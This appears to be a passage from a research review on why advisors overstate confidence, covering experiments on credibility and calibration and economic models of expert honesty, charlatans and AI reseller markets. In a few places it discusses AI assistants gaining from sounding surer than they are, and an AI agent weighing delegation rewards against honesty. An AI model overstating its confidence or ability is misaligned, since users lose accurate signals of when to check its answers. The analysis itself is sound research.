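The researchers then tested whether greater confidence made people more persuasive. Just before the interviews, a computer drew a colored ball for each person hoping to persuade an employer, as a hint about their result. Three quarters of the balls were black for people in the top two, and three quarters were red for everyone else. Some people therefore got the wrong color by chance, which made them more or less confident for reasons unrelated to their ability. Each percentage point of extra confidence raised employers' estimates by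 about 0.32 points, even though employers earned more for judging accurately. About half of this effect came from the probability that people stated aloud and half from their manner.

Some employers first took a short tutorial on how to spot lies. The researchers expected them to respond more strongly to sincere confidence, but the estimated effect in this group was negative and not statistically significant. A single comparison with a wide margin of error is weak evidence that training protects buyers, but it suggests that the advantage of believing one's own exaggerations depends on the listener.

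Van Zant's finding that self-deception did not drive advisors' overconfidence need not conflict with this, because the two studies measured different things. Schwardmann and van der Weele measured what people privately believed about their own ability before they had to persuade others of it. Van Zant looked mainly at how much more confident advisors' public judgments were than their private ones. An advisor could become a little too sure in private and then express even more confidence to a client.

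How to correct overstated confidence depends on whether advisors know they are exaggerating. Those who do know roughly how sure they are and could say so if honesty were better rewarded, but advisors who have persuaded themselves would give the same inflated figure even under oath. Advisors can also exaggerate without intending to, which is relevant to AI models that acquire a confident manner in training.

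### Learning confidence from colleagues

Advisors also pick up confidence from the people around them. Cheng, Anderson and Tenney tested this in six studies in *The social transmission of overconfidence* (2021). When they randomly assigned people to work in pairs, partners grew more alike in how much they overestimated their rank against others. In a more controlled experiment, people who observed overconfident peers became more overconfident.

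The effect carried over to different tasks and lasted for days. It also passed from one person to another through an intermediary, and people did not report being aware of it. However, they picked up overconfidence only from members of their own group. The opposite result was also plausible, since other research has found that people often respond to a dominant person by becoming more submissive.

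This could allow exaggeration to persist in a firm after the original reason for it has gone. New recruits to a brokerage could learn from their colleagues to sound certain without noticing that it wins clients. Cheng and colleagues mention earlier research in which banking and trading employees were more overconfident about their knowledge of finance than students preparing for the same careers. That pattern fits learning on the job, although overconfident recruits may also be more likely to stay.

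Whether overconfidence spreads between competitors is less clear, because they may see one another as outsiders. Cheng and colleagues also studied people's belief that they were better than others, while Moore's advisors overstated the precision of their estimates. A forecaster can believe they are better than the others and still give a range wide enough to reflect their uncertainty.

### Larger stakes and longer careers

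Eight rounds of guessing weights are a short career. Suppose again that four advisors are each right 70% of the time. If all of them are candid and buyers forgive their mistakes, each makes a quarter of the sales, which over eight rounds adds up to two full rounds' worth. Now suppose one claims certainty and attracts every buyer, but loses them all for good after the first mistake. That advisor can expect

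1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7⁷ ≈ 3.1

full rounds of sales. Exaggeration therefore wins in an eight-round market even when buyers are unforgiving, and candor pulls ahead only from the fourteenth round. A physician with thirty years of practice ahead has more to lose, though a newsletter writer who can start again under another name may not.

The sums in these experiments were also small compared with a pension or a lawsuit. Larger stakes might make clients check advisors more carefully, but they might also make clients depend on them more, so the overall effect is unclear. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) used data from a Norwegian television game show whose contestants could ask for advice on numerical estimates. Contestants were more likely to ask for advice when the stakes were higher, and they gave it an average weight of 0.58, more than they gave their own estimates. Their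 advisors were relatives, celebrities and viewers from their hometown, not people competing for business, so the study shows only that people can rely heavily on advice when a lot depends on it.

Most of the advisors in these experiments were volunteers with no license to lose and no professional standards to uphold, although Van Zant's survey of professionals is a partial exception. Advisors' guesses in the weight-guessing task were also unusually easy to check, because every photograph had a correct answer and buyers could see which advisors had been wrong. Patients and motorists often cannot see whether an advisor was wrong, so they may be even less able than Moore's volunteers to discipline an overconfident one.

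## Whether people punish overconfidence when they learn who was right

Buyers in Moore's weight-guessing market kept favoring confidence even though they could see who had been wrong. In other experiments, mistakes hurt confident advisors more than hesitant ones. According to the calibration hypothesis, people credit confidence only until they can check it, and then penalize confident errors. The evidence for this hypothesis is strongest when people learn the correct answer after receiving advice, and when that feedback is free and hard to miss.

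### Witnesses who make a mistake

Elizabeth Tenney and three colleagues tested the hypothesis on courtroom testimony in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). Jarrett (2007) describes both experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students read one of four versions of a transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain, and in half of the versions the witness put a thief's departure an hour and a half earlier than the victim did. Students found the sure witness more credible than the uncertain one when there was no error, but less credible when there was. They were as likely to reach a guilty verdict when an uncertain prosecution witness made the error as when a sure one made none.

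In the second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the hesitant one more credible. The mistake was not about the accident, so participants seem to have taken it as evidence of how far they could trust the witness's confidence in general.

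That is a reasonable inference. Suppose half of all confident advisors are as good as they sound and are right 95% of the time, while the other half are bluffers who are right 50% of the time. Hesitant advisors say they are 60% sure and are right 60% of the time. Before any feedback, a client can expect a confident advisor to be right 72.5% of the time. But a mistake is ten times as likely to come from a bluffer, so after one mistake the chance that the advisor is genuine falls from one in two to one in eleven. The client should now expect an accuracy of

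(1/11) × 0.95 + (10/11) × 0.5 ≈ 54%

A hesitant advisor who makes a mistake stays at 60%, because a 60% claim already allows for mistakes, so one error is enough to put the confident advisor behind. This depends on bluffers knowing less than hesitant advisors. If bluffers were also right 60% of the time, a confident advisor who made one mistake would drop only to 64% and would still be the better choice.

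MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney described this as a two-step process in 2008. People assume confidence is a valid cue when they have no other information, but override that assumption when they see how well an informant's confidence matches the facts. The second step seems to be harder. According to *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, children of five and six used both confidence and accuracy to judge informants, but only adults discredited informants whose confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. To do that, a listener has to remember how sure someone was and compare it with what happened. The witness experiments made this easy by putting all the information in a short text.

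### Advisors whose mistakes are obvious

Sah and colleagues tested advisors instead of witnesses. In their first study, 184 people guessed weights from ten photographs, and better estimates improved their chances of winning a $100 prize. Each had either a confident advisor, whose confidence averaged 95%, or a hesitant one, whose confidence averaged 30%. Participants learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs. Accurate advisors were right on all five, while inaccurate ones missed each by two to four ten-pound ranges. Participants later rated their advisor on six qualities, including competence and reliability, which the researchers averaged into a credibility score.

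The second study had 377 participants and only five photographs, and one group got the same kind of free feedback. The table shows average credibility for both.

| Advisor | First study | Second study, free feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and accurate | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Hesitant and accurate | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Hesitant and inaccurate | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Confident and inaccurate | 2.23 | 2.39 |

In the first study, being wrong lowered a confident advisor's score by 1.77 points and a hesitant advisor's by 0.83. The confident, inaccurate advisor scored lowest in both studies, as the calibration hypothesis predicts. Participants were more forgiving of advisors who were hesitant but accurate. These advisors scored slightly lower than confident, accurate ones in the first study, and the difference was not statistically significant in the second.

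These scores also give a rough estimate of how often an advisor must be right to benefit from sounding sure. In the first study, confidence added 0.33 points for an advisor who was right and took away 0.61 from one who was wrong. If scores for mixed records fall proportionally in between, an advisor gains from sounding 95% sure whenever they are right more than about 65% of the time. With the second study's figures, the threshold is about 81%. Free feedback would therefore discourage weak advisors from bluffing, but an advisor who was right 85% of the time might still do better by claiming 95%.

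Feedback affected participants' estimates differently from their ratings. In the first study, the average weight of advice was 0.84 for accurate advisors and 0.54 for inaccurate ones, and confidence made no significant difference. Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, point out that participants had little reason to track confidence from one photograph to the next, since each advisor was either always right or always wrong. Perhaps more surprisingly, people still moved about halfway toward an advisor who had been wrong every time. They may have thought the advisor's view of the whole body was still useful.

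### When feedback is missing or costs money

A second group in Sah and colleagues' second study never learned whether their advisor was right. The average weight of advice in this group was 0.93 for confident advisors and 0.60 for hesitant ones, and accuracy made no difference. The group also rated confident advisors as more credible, at 3.54 compared with 3.20 for hesitant ones.

Participants rated the credibility of a confident, accurate advisor at 3.54 without feedback and 4.41 with it, so they withheld some credit until they had proof. But they followed the advice about as much either way, with the advisor's influence at 0.89 without feedback and 0.84 with it. An advisor who wants to be seen as credible therefore has a reason to publish good results, but one who only wants people to follow the advice may not need to.

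A third group could pay one lottery ticket before each photograph to find out how close the advisor's next guess was. They could win at most two tickets per photograph, so declining was sensible at least some of the time. About 44% bought feedback at least once. The share was 53% among those with a hesitant advisor and 35% among those with a confident one. Out of five opportunities, participants bought feedback an average of 1.58 times when the advisor was hesitant and 0.63 times when the advisor was confident.

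Confidence therefore not only persuades clients but also discourages them from checking. The ratings from the other two groups show how much this could matter to an advisor who is always wrong. If nobody checks, this advisor scores 3.54 by sounding confident and 3.20 by sounding hesitant. A client who checks will give 2.39 or 2.98 instead. If 35% of clients check the confident advisor and 53% check the hesitant one, the average scores are

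confident: 0.65 × 3.54 + 0.35 × 2.39 ≈ 3.14

hesitant: 0.47 × 3.20 + 0.53 × 2.98 ≈ 3.08

Bluffing does slightly better. If 53% of clients checked the confident advisor too, that advisor's average would fall to 2.93 and bluffing would no longer be worthwhile. The calculation assumes that people who buy feedback learn as much as people who get all of it free, which overstates what buyers learn. But it shows how an advisor can benefit from confidence even when many clients would punish it if they learned who was right.

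In this third group, confident and hesitant advisors did not differ significantly in credibility, but confident advisors had more influence, with a weight of 0.77 against 0.54. The difference came from participants who never bought feedback, who gave confident advisors a weight of 0.83 and hesitant ones 0.42. Participants who did buy feedback gave the two almost identical weights. The feedback may not have caused this, because participants chose whether to buy it, and people who check may also be less easily swayed by confidence. The finding that confidence reduced checking does not have this weakness, because the researchers assigned advisors at random.

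Sah and colleagues expect overconfidence to backfire for meteorologists and sports handicappers, whose forecasts are easy to check. They are less hopeful about political candidates and management consultants, whose predictions are often vague or conditional and take a long time to test. Their own participants were mostly students who read written advice and knew nothing about how the advisor was paid. Clients who suspect a sales pitch may check the advice more often than these participants did.

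### When the exaggeration is smaller

Price and Stone's students also had feedback on their advisors, yet they preferred the overconfident one. Sah and colleagues suggest this was partly because the students made no estimates of their own and apparently had no money at stake, so they may have paid less attention. The exaggeration was also much harder to spot, because the extreme advisor made the same predictions with 15 points more confidence. Both advisors were right about 18 of the 24 stocks, and on those 18 the extreme advisor looked better.

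Under Yates's formula, 15 points of overconfidence made the extreme advisor's Brier score worse by 0.15², or 0.0225, if the moderate advisor was perfectly calibrated. In Sah and colleagues' experiments, an advisor who was 95% sure and always wrong would score 0.9025, while one who was 30% sure and always wrong would score 0.09, a gap about 36 times as large. People who punish the overconfidence in those experiments may not even notice 15 points of it.

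Stanciu and Fiser tested whether people can correct for a gap of about 15 points when they get plenty of help. Sixty participants recruited online watched two fictional advisors decide, over 120 trials, which of two pictures showed a certain alien. Both advisors marked their confidence on a slider, and then the correct answer appeared. Every 30 trials, a summary showed each advisor's accuracy and average confidence. The participants then placed 60 bets without seeing the pictures, relying only on the advisors, who always disagreed.

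Half of the participants saw a well-calibrated advisor and an equally accurate but overconfident one. Their best strategy was to subtract about 15 points from the overconfident advisor's stated confidence and then follow whichever advisor was surer. On average, they subtracted nothing, although individuals varied widely. The other half saw a calibrated advisor and an underconfident one, and should have added about 15 points to the underconfident advisor's stated confidence. Instead, they favored the calibrated advisor, who sounded surer, by about four points more than stated confidence alone would justify. When asked whom they would rather work with, 77% of this group chose the calibrated advisor. In the first group, 60% chose the overconfident advisor, though that majority could have been due to chance.

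Participants had understood the task. When two advisors were equally confident but one was right more often, they favored the better one by about 13 points, close to the ideal of 15. They could learn who was more accurate but did not learn whose confidence was inflated. They had no reason to suspect that either advisor was exaggerating on purpose, and the slider had only verbal labels, so some may not have read it as a scale of probabilities. Even so, they saw 120 scored predictions from each advisor and regular summaries comparing the two, and few real clients ever get that much feedback.

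### Confidence that is hard to pin down

Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) found that people can escape punishment for overconfidence, even after it is revealed, when they show it mainly in their manner. In three studies, the researchers either measured how overconfident people were in groups or varied how confidently people behaved, through vocal tone and posture. Confident people gained higher status. After seeing clear evidence of everyone's actual performance, others did not give overconfident people lower status than people who had judged themselves accurately.

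This seemed to conflict with the witness experiments, so Tenney joined Anderson, Moore and two others to find out why. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), they asked people to choose either a confident or a cautious partner for a task, reading emotions from photographs of faces, with a cash prize at stake. Some participants read the candidates' own assessments, in which the confident candidate claimed to have done better than the vast majority in a practice round and the cautious one expected a below-average score. Other participants saw videos in which the candidates only talked about things like where they were from. The confident one stretched his arms over the neighboring chairs and spoke firmly, while the cautious one looked down and spoke softly. Participants then learned that both candidates had done equally badly, and chose again.

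The table shows the share who chose the confident candidate before and after they learned the scores.

| Experiment | Stated in words: before | After | Shown in manner: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, online | 68% | 40% | 69% | 67% |
| Women, online | 69% | 38% | 71% | 66% |
| Men, in person or in writing | 60% | 37% | 66% | 65% |

Candidates who had said they were confident lost their lead and fell behind, while those who had only looked confident kept almost all of theirs. In the last experiment, both candidates scored about average, so the one who had predicted a below-average score was also wrong. Participants still preferred him, which again suggests that people forgive modesty more readily than boasting.

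One objection is that someone who talks confidently about his hometown has claimed nothing about reading faces, so participants had no overconfidence to punish. Tenney and colleagues think this ambiguity is what protects such people, and call it plausible deniability. In another experiment, both candidates denied ever having been confident in their ability after the bad result came out. On a six-point scale of believability, participants gave this denial an average of 3.63 when it came from a man who had only looked confident, and 2.33 when it came from one who had said he was confident.

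The researchers then removed the ambiguity. They showed 536 people the same silent footage of a man using a tablet, either nodding and fluent or slow and hesitant. Half the viewers thought he was taking the emotion test, and the other half thought he was rating products. Among viewers who thought it was the test, the share choosing the confident man fell from 83% to 47% once they knew the scores. Among the rest, it fell only from 77% to 63%. People will therefore hold a confident manner against someone if they can connect it to the task that went wrong. Even then, the confident man mostly lost his advantage, since 47% is not significantly below half.

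The last experiment in the series used advisors with mixed records, a setup more typical of advice markets. Students acting as managers watched two employees recommend two business decisions each. One employee was confident about both decisions and the other about only one. Each turned out to be right once and wrong once. When the employees had also stated their confidence in words, the share of students who thought the confident one was better at the job fell from 71% to 42%, and 68% said they would believe the cautious one about a further decision. Other students watched with the sound off, so they could not match the confident manner to a particular decision. Among them, the share fell from 73% to 56%, and 57% expected the confident employee to be right next time.

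If a client asks how sure an advisor is about a specific claim and writes down the answer, the advisor can't later deny having expressed that level of confidence. An advisor who communicates only in writing, whether a newsletter author or an AI assistant, can't show confidence through posture, but a fluent, unhesitating style may have a similar effect.

### Judging advisors without knowing the answer

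Clients who never learn the right answer can still compare an advisor's opinion with their own. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) asked 46 people to judge, over 500 trials, which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots. After a first answer, participants usually heard from one of four virtual advisors and could then change their minds. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. In each of these pairs, one advisor was always right when saying "I'm sure", while the other's certainty was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback.

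Across the two groups, participants gave higher ratings to advisors who were more accurate and to those who were right more often when they sounded sure than when they didn't. The ratings did not differ reliably between people who had feedback and people who did not. But the group without feedback had only 23 members, and within it both preferences fell just short of statistical significance. The experiment also provides little evidence about overconfidence itself, because all four advisors sounded sure equally often. It tested whether people value a link between an advisor's certainty and accuracy, which forecasters call resolution.

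Pescetelli and Yeung's explanation is that people trust advisors who agree with them, especially when they are confident in their own answer. If a client is right with probability *a* and an advisor with probability *b*, and their errors are independent, they will agree on a two-way question with probability

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that participants were right about 71% of the time. At that accuracy, a participant would agree with the better advisors on about 63% of trials and with the worse ones on about 54%. Agreement therefore shows which advisor is better, but a 20-point difference in accuracy appears as a difference of only about 9 points in agreement. People can see the difference more clearly when they give more weight to the cases where they feel sure.

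This works only for people who know something about the subject. If *a* is 50%, the client agrees with every advisor half the time, however good the advisor is.

Clients can also be misled if they make the same mistakes as their advisor. People who draw on the same news or share the same biases agree even when they are wrong, which makes the advisor seem more accurate than the advisor really is. Pescetelli and Yeung created this overlap in two further experiments and found that it distorted participants' trust in ways that depended on whether they received feedback. An investor who is already sure that a share will rise may take an overconfident advisor's agreement as proof of skill and see no need to check.

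## What reputation can and cannot discipline in theory

Participants in the advice experiments made mistakes that a careful client would avoid, such as crediting an overconfident advisor with more correct calls than the advisor had made. Economists usually assume that clients draw the right conclusions from whatever they see, and ask whether advisors who depend on such clients would be honest. If they would not, teaching clients to reason better will not be enough, and clients will need information they currently lack.

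### Why experts guess when they do not know

In *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2020), an official deciding how strictly to regulate a chemical asks an expert whether it is harmful. The expert learns the answer only if he is competent enough to understand the research and the research settles the question. A competent expert always learns whether the question can be answered, but an incompetent one does not learn even that. An expert may therefore lack an answer because he is incompetent or because nobody can answer the question.

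The official hears the expert, chooses a policy, and then judges how likely he is to be competent, though she may learn more before making that judgment. In the main analysis, the expert cares almost entirely about how competent he seems. Ideally, experts who know the answer would report it and the rest would say "I don't know", so that the official could choose a moderate policy when the evidence is missing. This is impossible if she never learns more and the expert cares only about his reputation, because anyone can claim to know, and so she learns nothing from what experts say.

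Admitting ignorance can lower an expert's reputation even with state validation, which means checking afterwards whether the answer was correct. Suppose that 60% of experts are competent, 30% of questions are answerable, and the chemical is as likely to be harmful as harmless. Out of 100 experts, 18 are competent and have an answer, 42 are competent but have an unanswerable question, and 40 are incompetent. If the 82 without an answer all admit it, the official will think that each of them has a 42 in 82 chance of being competent, so saying "I don't know" lowers an expert's reputation from 60% to about 51%.

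Now suppose one of the 82 guesses instead. Half the time he is right, and the official takes him for an informed expert, who must be competent. The other half of the time he is wrong, and she realizes that he did not know. But she already thinks that an expert who doesn't know has a 51% chance of being competent, so a wrong guess leaves him no worse off than an admission would. On average, guessing earns him a reputation of

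0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 51% ≈ 76%

More generally, if *r* is the reputation an expert gets for admitting ignorance and *p* is the chance that a guess is right, guessing earns at least *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*, which is always more than *r*. Backus and Little conclude that state validation alone never gets an expert who cares only about reputation to admit uncertainty. It does let experts who know the answer report it credibly, but the others guess. In the example, the official gets 100 answers, of which about 59 are right, instead of the 18 reliable answers and 82 admissions of ignorance that honest experts would give her.

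The working-paper version, *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018), opens with a story from the writer Michael Lewis about Daryl Morey's job interview at the consulting firm McKinsey. The interviewers told Morey he was not certain enough in his opinions. He said this was because he wasn't certain, and they answered that clients were paying too much for him to be unsure.

Backus and Little rule out, as an empty threat, the official treating every wrong guess as proof of incompetence. A competent expert with an unanswerable question knows no more about the chemical than an incompetent one and has the same incentives, so Backus and Little assume that both would guess equally often. The official then can't tell from a wrong guess which of them made it. Under a looser definition of equilibrium, the official could hold the harsher belief, and the results are similar but less clear-cut. In the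 example, that belief would cut the value of guessing to 50%, barely below the 51% for admitting ignorance. If the chemical had a 55% chance of being harmful, guessing "harmful" would be worth 55% and would again be better than admitting ignorance.

Participants in Sah and colleagues' study judged advisors who were confident and wrong more harshly than this official does, and real clients may too. Checking answers may therefore discourage bluffing more in practice than in the model.

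The model also covers only a single question. Over many questions, competent experts who guessed whenever they had to would be right 65% of the time and incompetent ones 50%, so a track record would eventually show who was competent. But if clients count only correct answers, a track record gives experts no reason to say "I don't know". AI tests that give no credit for declining to answer have the same problem.

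### Checking whether the question had an answer

Backus and Little's solution is difficulty validation, or checking afterwards whether the question could have been answered. Suppose the official learns only this. A competent expert without an answer knows that the question has none. He can safely say so, because the check will confirm it and his reputation will stay at 60%. If he guesses, the check will show that he claimed to know something unknowable, and his reputation will fall to zero.

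An incompetent expert has to take a risk either way. If he says "I don't know", there is a 70% chance that the question was unanswerable, in which case he looks like any other expert and keeps a reputation of 60%. If the question was answerable, he stands exposed, because a competent expert would have known. If he guesses, he passes for competent when the question was answerable and stands exposed when it was not. His expected reputation is

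admitting: 0.7 × 60% = 42%

guessing: 0.3 × 100% = 30%

He therefore admits ignorance too, and every expert is honest. If *c* is the share of competent experts and *q* the share of answerable questions, this works when (1 − *q*)*c* is at least *q*, or

*q* ≤ *c* ÷ (1 + *c*)

If 60% of experts are competent, the limit is 37.5%. Honesty is easiest to get when most experts are competent and most questions are hard, a combination Backus and Little associate with academic research.

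The result also requires experts to care at least slightly about the decision. The official never checks which answer was right, so an expert indifferent to the outcome has no reason to report the true answer rather than the opposite one. The official could also remove this problem by checking both the answer and the difficulty of the question.

Above the limit, incompetent experts start to guess. Throughout the table, 60% of experts are competent, and Backus and Little's formula gives how often the incompetent ones admit ignorance.

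| Answerable questions | Competent experts who say "I don't know" | Incompetent experts who say it | Chance that someone who says it is competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 100% | 51% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 70% | 30% | 0% | 100% |

When most questions have answers, incompetent experts don't dare to admit that they lack one. Competent experts can say "I don't know" because they know a check would show that the question had no answer, so saying it becomes a sign of competence.

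Easier questions can lead to worse decisions. In Backus and Little's example, a policy scores 1 if it is exactly right and 0 if it is exactly wrong, and an official with no advice would average 0.75. When 37.5% of questions are answerable and everyone is honest, the average is 0.806. When 50% are answerable, it falls to 0.795, because the harm from incompetent experts' guesses outweighs the benefit of competent experts knowing more answers.

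Experts who care enough about the decision will be honest regardless of the official checks. In the original example, with state validation alone, an expert would have to care about the quality of the policy almost exactly as much as about his reputation, measured on Backus and Little's scales. That may be realistic for a doctor treating a relative. Backus and Little think it is less realistic for large policy questions, which affect an expert's own life much less than his professional standing does.

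Events sometimes reveal how hard a question was. An extremely close election, for instance, suggests that nobody could have been sure of the winner. More often the client needs an expert to judge the difficulty, such as a peer reviewer who can tell whether a study could support its conclusion. The 2018 version suggests having experts manage other experts, particularly where hard questions are common. Clients in ordinary advice markets may be unable to tell a hard question from an easy one. This should be less of a problem for people who test AI systems, because they can write questions that have no answer and see whether the system gives one anyway.

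### Charlatans in a market with fair prices

Unlike Backus and Little's official, who can only think less of an expert, a client in a market can also pay less. *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2022) models a market in which the ability to pay less protects clients surprisingly well. A charlatan in the model knows they lack a skill and sells the service anyway. Skilled people are scarce and fixed in number, while potential charlatans are plentiful.

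Clients see a noisy public signal of each seller's skill, such as an exam grade or the result of an apprenticeship. Skilled sellers tend to get better results, but some charlatans are lucky. In the full model, set out in the working paper of the same title (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2019), clients correctly work out the chance that a seller is skilled and pay accordingly. Sellers with very poor results can't charge enough to make the work worthwhile, so the market sets a minimum standard without a regulator. Some charlatans always meet that standard, and competition lowers their prices but doesn't drive them out.

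Suppose there are ten potential charlatans for each skilled seller, and as many clients as potential charlatans. The service is worth $1,000 to every client if the seller is skilled and nothing otherwise. Skilled sellers average one point more than charlatans on an exam, and scores in each group have a standard deviation of one point. Charlatans lose nothing by trying to sell. In the model, a seller who scores one point above the skilled average has about a 31% chance of being skilled. Their service is worth $309 on average and costs $293, so the client gains $16. Clients of sellers with other scores gain the same amount, because competition from the weakest sellers, who work for nothing, holds down everyone's price.

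Now suppose a regulator identifies every charlatan. The charlatans all leave the market, and ten clients compete for each skilled seller, which raises the price to $1,000 and reduces the clients' gain to zero. Clients now know what they are buying, but they are slightly worse off than when most sellers were frauds. When clients value the service differently, some may gain from disclosure, but Berk and van Binsbergen prove that clients as a group lose if skill is scarce enough.

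Skilled sellers gain from disclosure because they no longer have to accept a price lowered by the risk of charlatans, so they have good reason to prove their skill if they can do so credibly. The 2022 version adds the result that the combined effect on buyers and sellers depends on the type of regulation. In the working paper, disclosure makes the two groups better off in total, while a licensing standard makes them worse off in total because it shuts out some skilled people who happened to get a bad signal.

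The result assumes that clients are not fooled, and the confidence heuristic puts that assumption in doubt. If a confident manner led clients to think that the seller in the example had a 50% chance of being skilled, they could easily pay more than $309 for a service worth $309 and lose money on average. Price and Stone's students made this kind of mistake when they judged the overconfident advisor more knowledgeable. Berk and van Binsbergen accept that government intervention could help clients who misjudge the odds, though they cite evidence that mutual fund investors do not misjudge them. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Regulating Charlatans Could Hurt Consumers*, van Binsbergen also asks whether governments know better who the charlatans are.

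They discuss two other exceptions. Disclosure can benefit clients when charlatans do serious harm, as a surgeon might by performing a needless operation, provided that becoming a charlatan is cheap and the available signals are poor. Clients may also gain in the long run if higher prices attract more skilled people. AI assistants fit the model worst on the supply of skill, because each seller in the model can serve only one client, whereas a good assistant can serve millions at once. Exposing bad assistants would therefore not make good ones scarce in the way that exposing bad surgeons might.

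### Resellers who can check AI answers

Many companies build products on AI models that they do not own. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models a competitive market of such firms, which buy answers from a model's developer and resell them to users. Each firm chooses which model to use and how much effort to put into checking answers before passing them on. Users can't see that effort. The chance that an answer is wrong is

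*h* = *h*₀ · exp(−*βe*)

where *h*₀ is the underlying model's error rate, *e* is checking effort and *β* is how effective checking is. If *β* is 0.7, one unit of effort cuts the error rate roughly in half, and each further unit halves it again. Meanwhile, each additional unit of effort costs more than the last.

A user pays a fixed price each period and leaves for good after the first error. The risk of losing the user is the firm's only reason to check. Without repeat business, the firm makes no effort, because it already has the user's payment and checking would cost money without bringing in any more. Competition then pushes the price down to what the firm pays for the model, and firms can compete only on which model they use.

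When users do return, the firm can lose their future business. Iyidogan and Ozkes give a numerical example in which the cheaper model is wrong 20% of the time and costs the firm 0.05 per answer. They set *β* to 0.7 and the cost of effort *e* to *e*²/8, and firms value income one period later at 95% of income now. A low-stakes user gains 1 from a correct answer and loses 1.5 from an error, while a high-stakes user gains 3 and loses 10.

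Checking effort in this example levels off at about 1.97. Iyidogan and Ozkes put the error rate at that point below 2%, but their formula gives

0.20 × exp(−0.7 × 1.97) ≈ 0.050

or about 5%. Even with the example's more expensive model, which starts with an error rate of 13%, the same effort would leave about 3.3%. Checking removes three quarters of the errors in either case, which is a large improvement but well short of what a hospital or law firm might expect from a figure below 2%.

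The formulas also show what keeps the firm honest. At this level of effort, checking costs 0.485 per answer and the price is about 0.87, which leaves a profit of 0.33. Over an average relationship, allowing for the firm's preference for earlier income, that profit is worth about 3.41. If the firm skips checking once, it saves 0.485 but raises the chance of losing the user by 15 percentage points. The expected loss is

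0.95 × 0.15 × 3.41 ≈ 0.485

so the firm has just enough reason to keep checking. The profit is essential to this. If competition removed it, losing a user would cost the firm nothing and it would stop checking.

Firms put more effort into checking as the share of high-stakes users rises, because these users will pay to reduce errors and firms compete to offer the contract that best suits the average user. Iyidogan and Ozkes therefore expect more careful and more expensive checking in fields such as law and medicine. Once high-stakes users make up about a quarter of the market, firms also switch to the more accurate model. But everyone gets the same contract, so low-stakes users limit how much checking firms can offer. At an effort of 1.97 with the cheaper model, a low-stakes user gains only about 0.005 per period, and slightly more checking would raise the price above what the service is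 worth to them.

This all assumes that users notice every error. If they noticed only half, skipping a check at the same price would cost the firm about 0.32 in expected future profit and still save it 0.485, so it would stop checking. To sustain the same effort, the price would have to rise to about 1.04, which is more than even a perfect answer is worth to a low-stakes user. If users noticed no errors, the market would work as if they never came back. Experiments would need to measure how often people catch an assistant's mistakes, but Sah and colleagues found that people bought less feedback on confident advisors. This is concerning because a firm that makes its answers sound surer may reduce the penalty for not checking them.

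*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) considers marketplaces of AI agents in which the platform sees only a noisy, biased stream of complaints, whereas reputation systems usually assume that feedback is linked to the truth. If people complain mainly about answers they dislike, an agent could lose standing for correcting a user and gain it for a mistake the user likes. The paper also points out that a seller run by a language model responds to its prompt and may not react to a penalty as a profit-seeking human would.

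Every firm in Iyidogan and Ozkes's model is equally able to check, so users don't need to work out which firm to trust. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models an AI agent whose honesty and ability the user doesn't know. The agent is rewarded whenever the user delegates a task to it, so it has to weigh the immediate gain from sounding capable against its future reputation.

### Competing providers with different aims

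*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives a more optimistic result. In its model, each AI company wants to steer users toward actions the company prefers. The paper analyzes when competition would still give users advice as good as they would get from an assistant that fully shared their aims.

The main assumption, which Collina and colleagues call market alignment, is that some weighted average of the companies' aims comes close to the user's. No single company has to share the user's aims, as long as their biases roughly cancel. One version of the game works like a procurement contest. Each company commits to how its assistant will behave, the user works out how useful each assistant would be, and then picks the best one. Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium

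user's result ≥ result with a perfectly aligned assistant − 2*ε*

where *ε* is the largest gap between the user's aims and the closest weighted average of the companies' aims.

Their example of drug companies that sponsor medical assistants shows why this works. Suppose half of patients do best on drug X and half on drug Y. The right drug is worth 1 to a patient and the wrong one 0.5. The maker of X cares about patients, but it also gains 0.3 whenever a patient takes X and loses 0.3 whenever a patient takes Y. The maker of Y has the opposite bias. On average the two biases cancel, so *ε* is zero.

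If X's maker had the only assistant, it would get a higher payoff from recommending X to everyone (0.75 + 0.3 = 1.05) than from recommending the right drug each time (1). Patients would average 0.75, and Y's maker would get only 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45. Y's maker could then raise its payoff to 1 by offering an honest assistant, which would win over the doctor. The biased assistant would lose its customers, and patients would get the right drug. The general proof likewise shows that if users were doing badly, at least one company would gain by offering them the ideal assistant.

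Biases don't cancel out when companies share them. Both manufacturers may prefer to sell a drug to patients who need none, and then no weighted average of the manufacturers' aims will match the patient's. Overconfidence could be such a bias if every company gains when users trust its answers and act on them. The guarantee then weakens quickly. With results scored from 0 to 1, an *ε* of 0.3 allows the user to end up 0.6 below the ideal.

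Collina and colleagues tested the assumption on moral judgments, movie ratings and opinion surveys. For the first two, they created 100 imperfect "AI" raters by rewording a prompt. The best weighted combination had about half the error of the best single rater on moral judgments and about a quarter on movies. The "human" moral judgments came from a language model, but the movie ratings came from people. In the opinion surveys, which compared nine language models with real respondents, weighted combinations again did better than the best single model. These tests are encouraging about differences in taste and values, but they provide little evidence about commercial motives, which the raters did not have.

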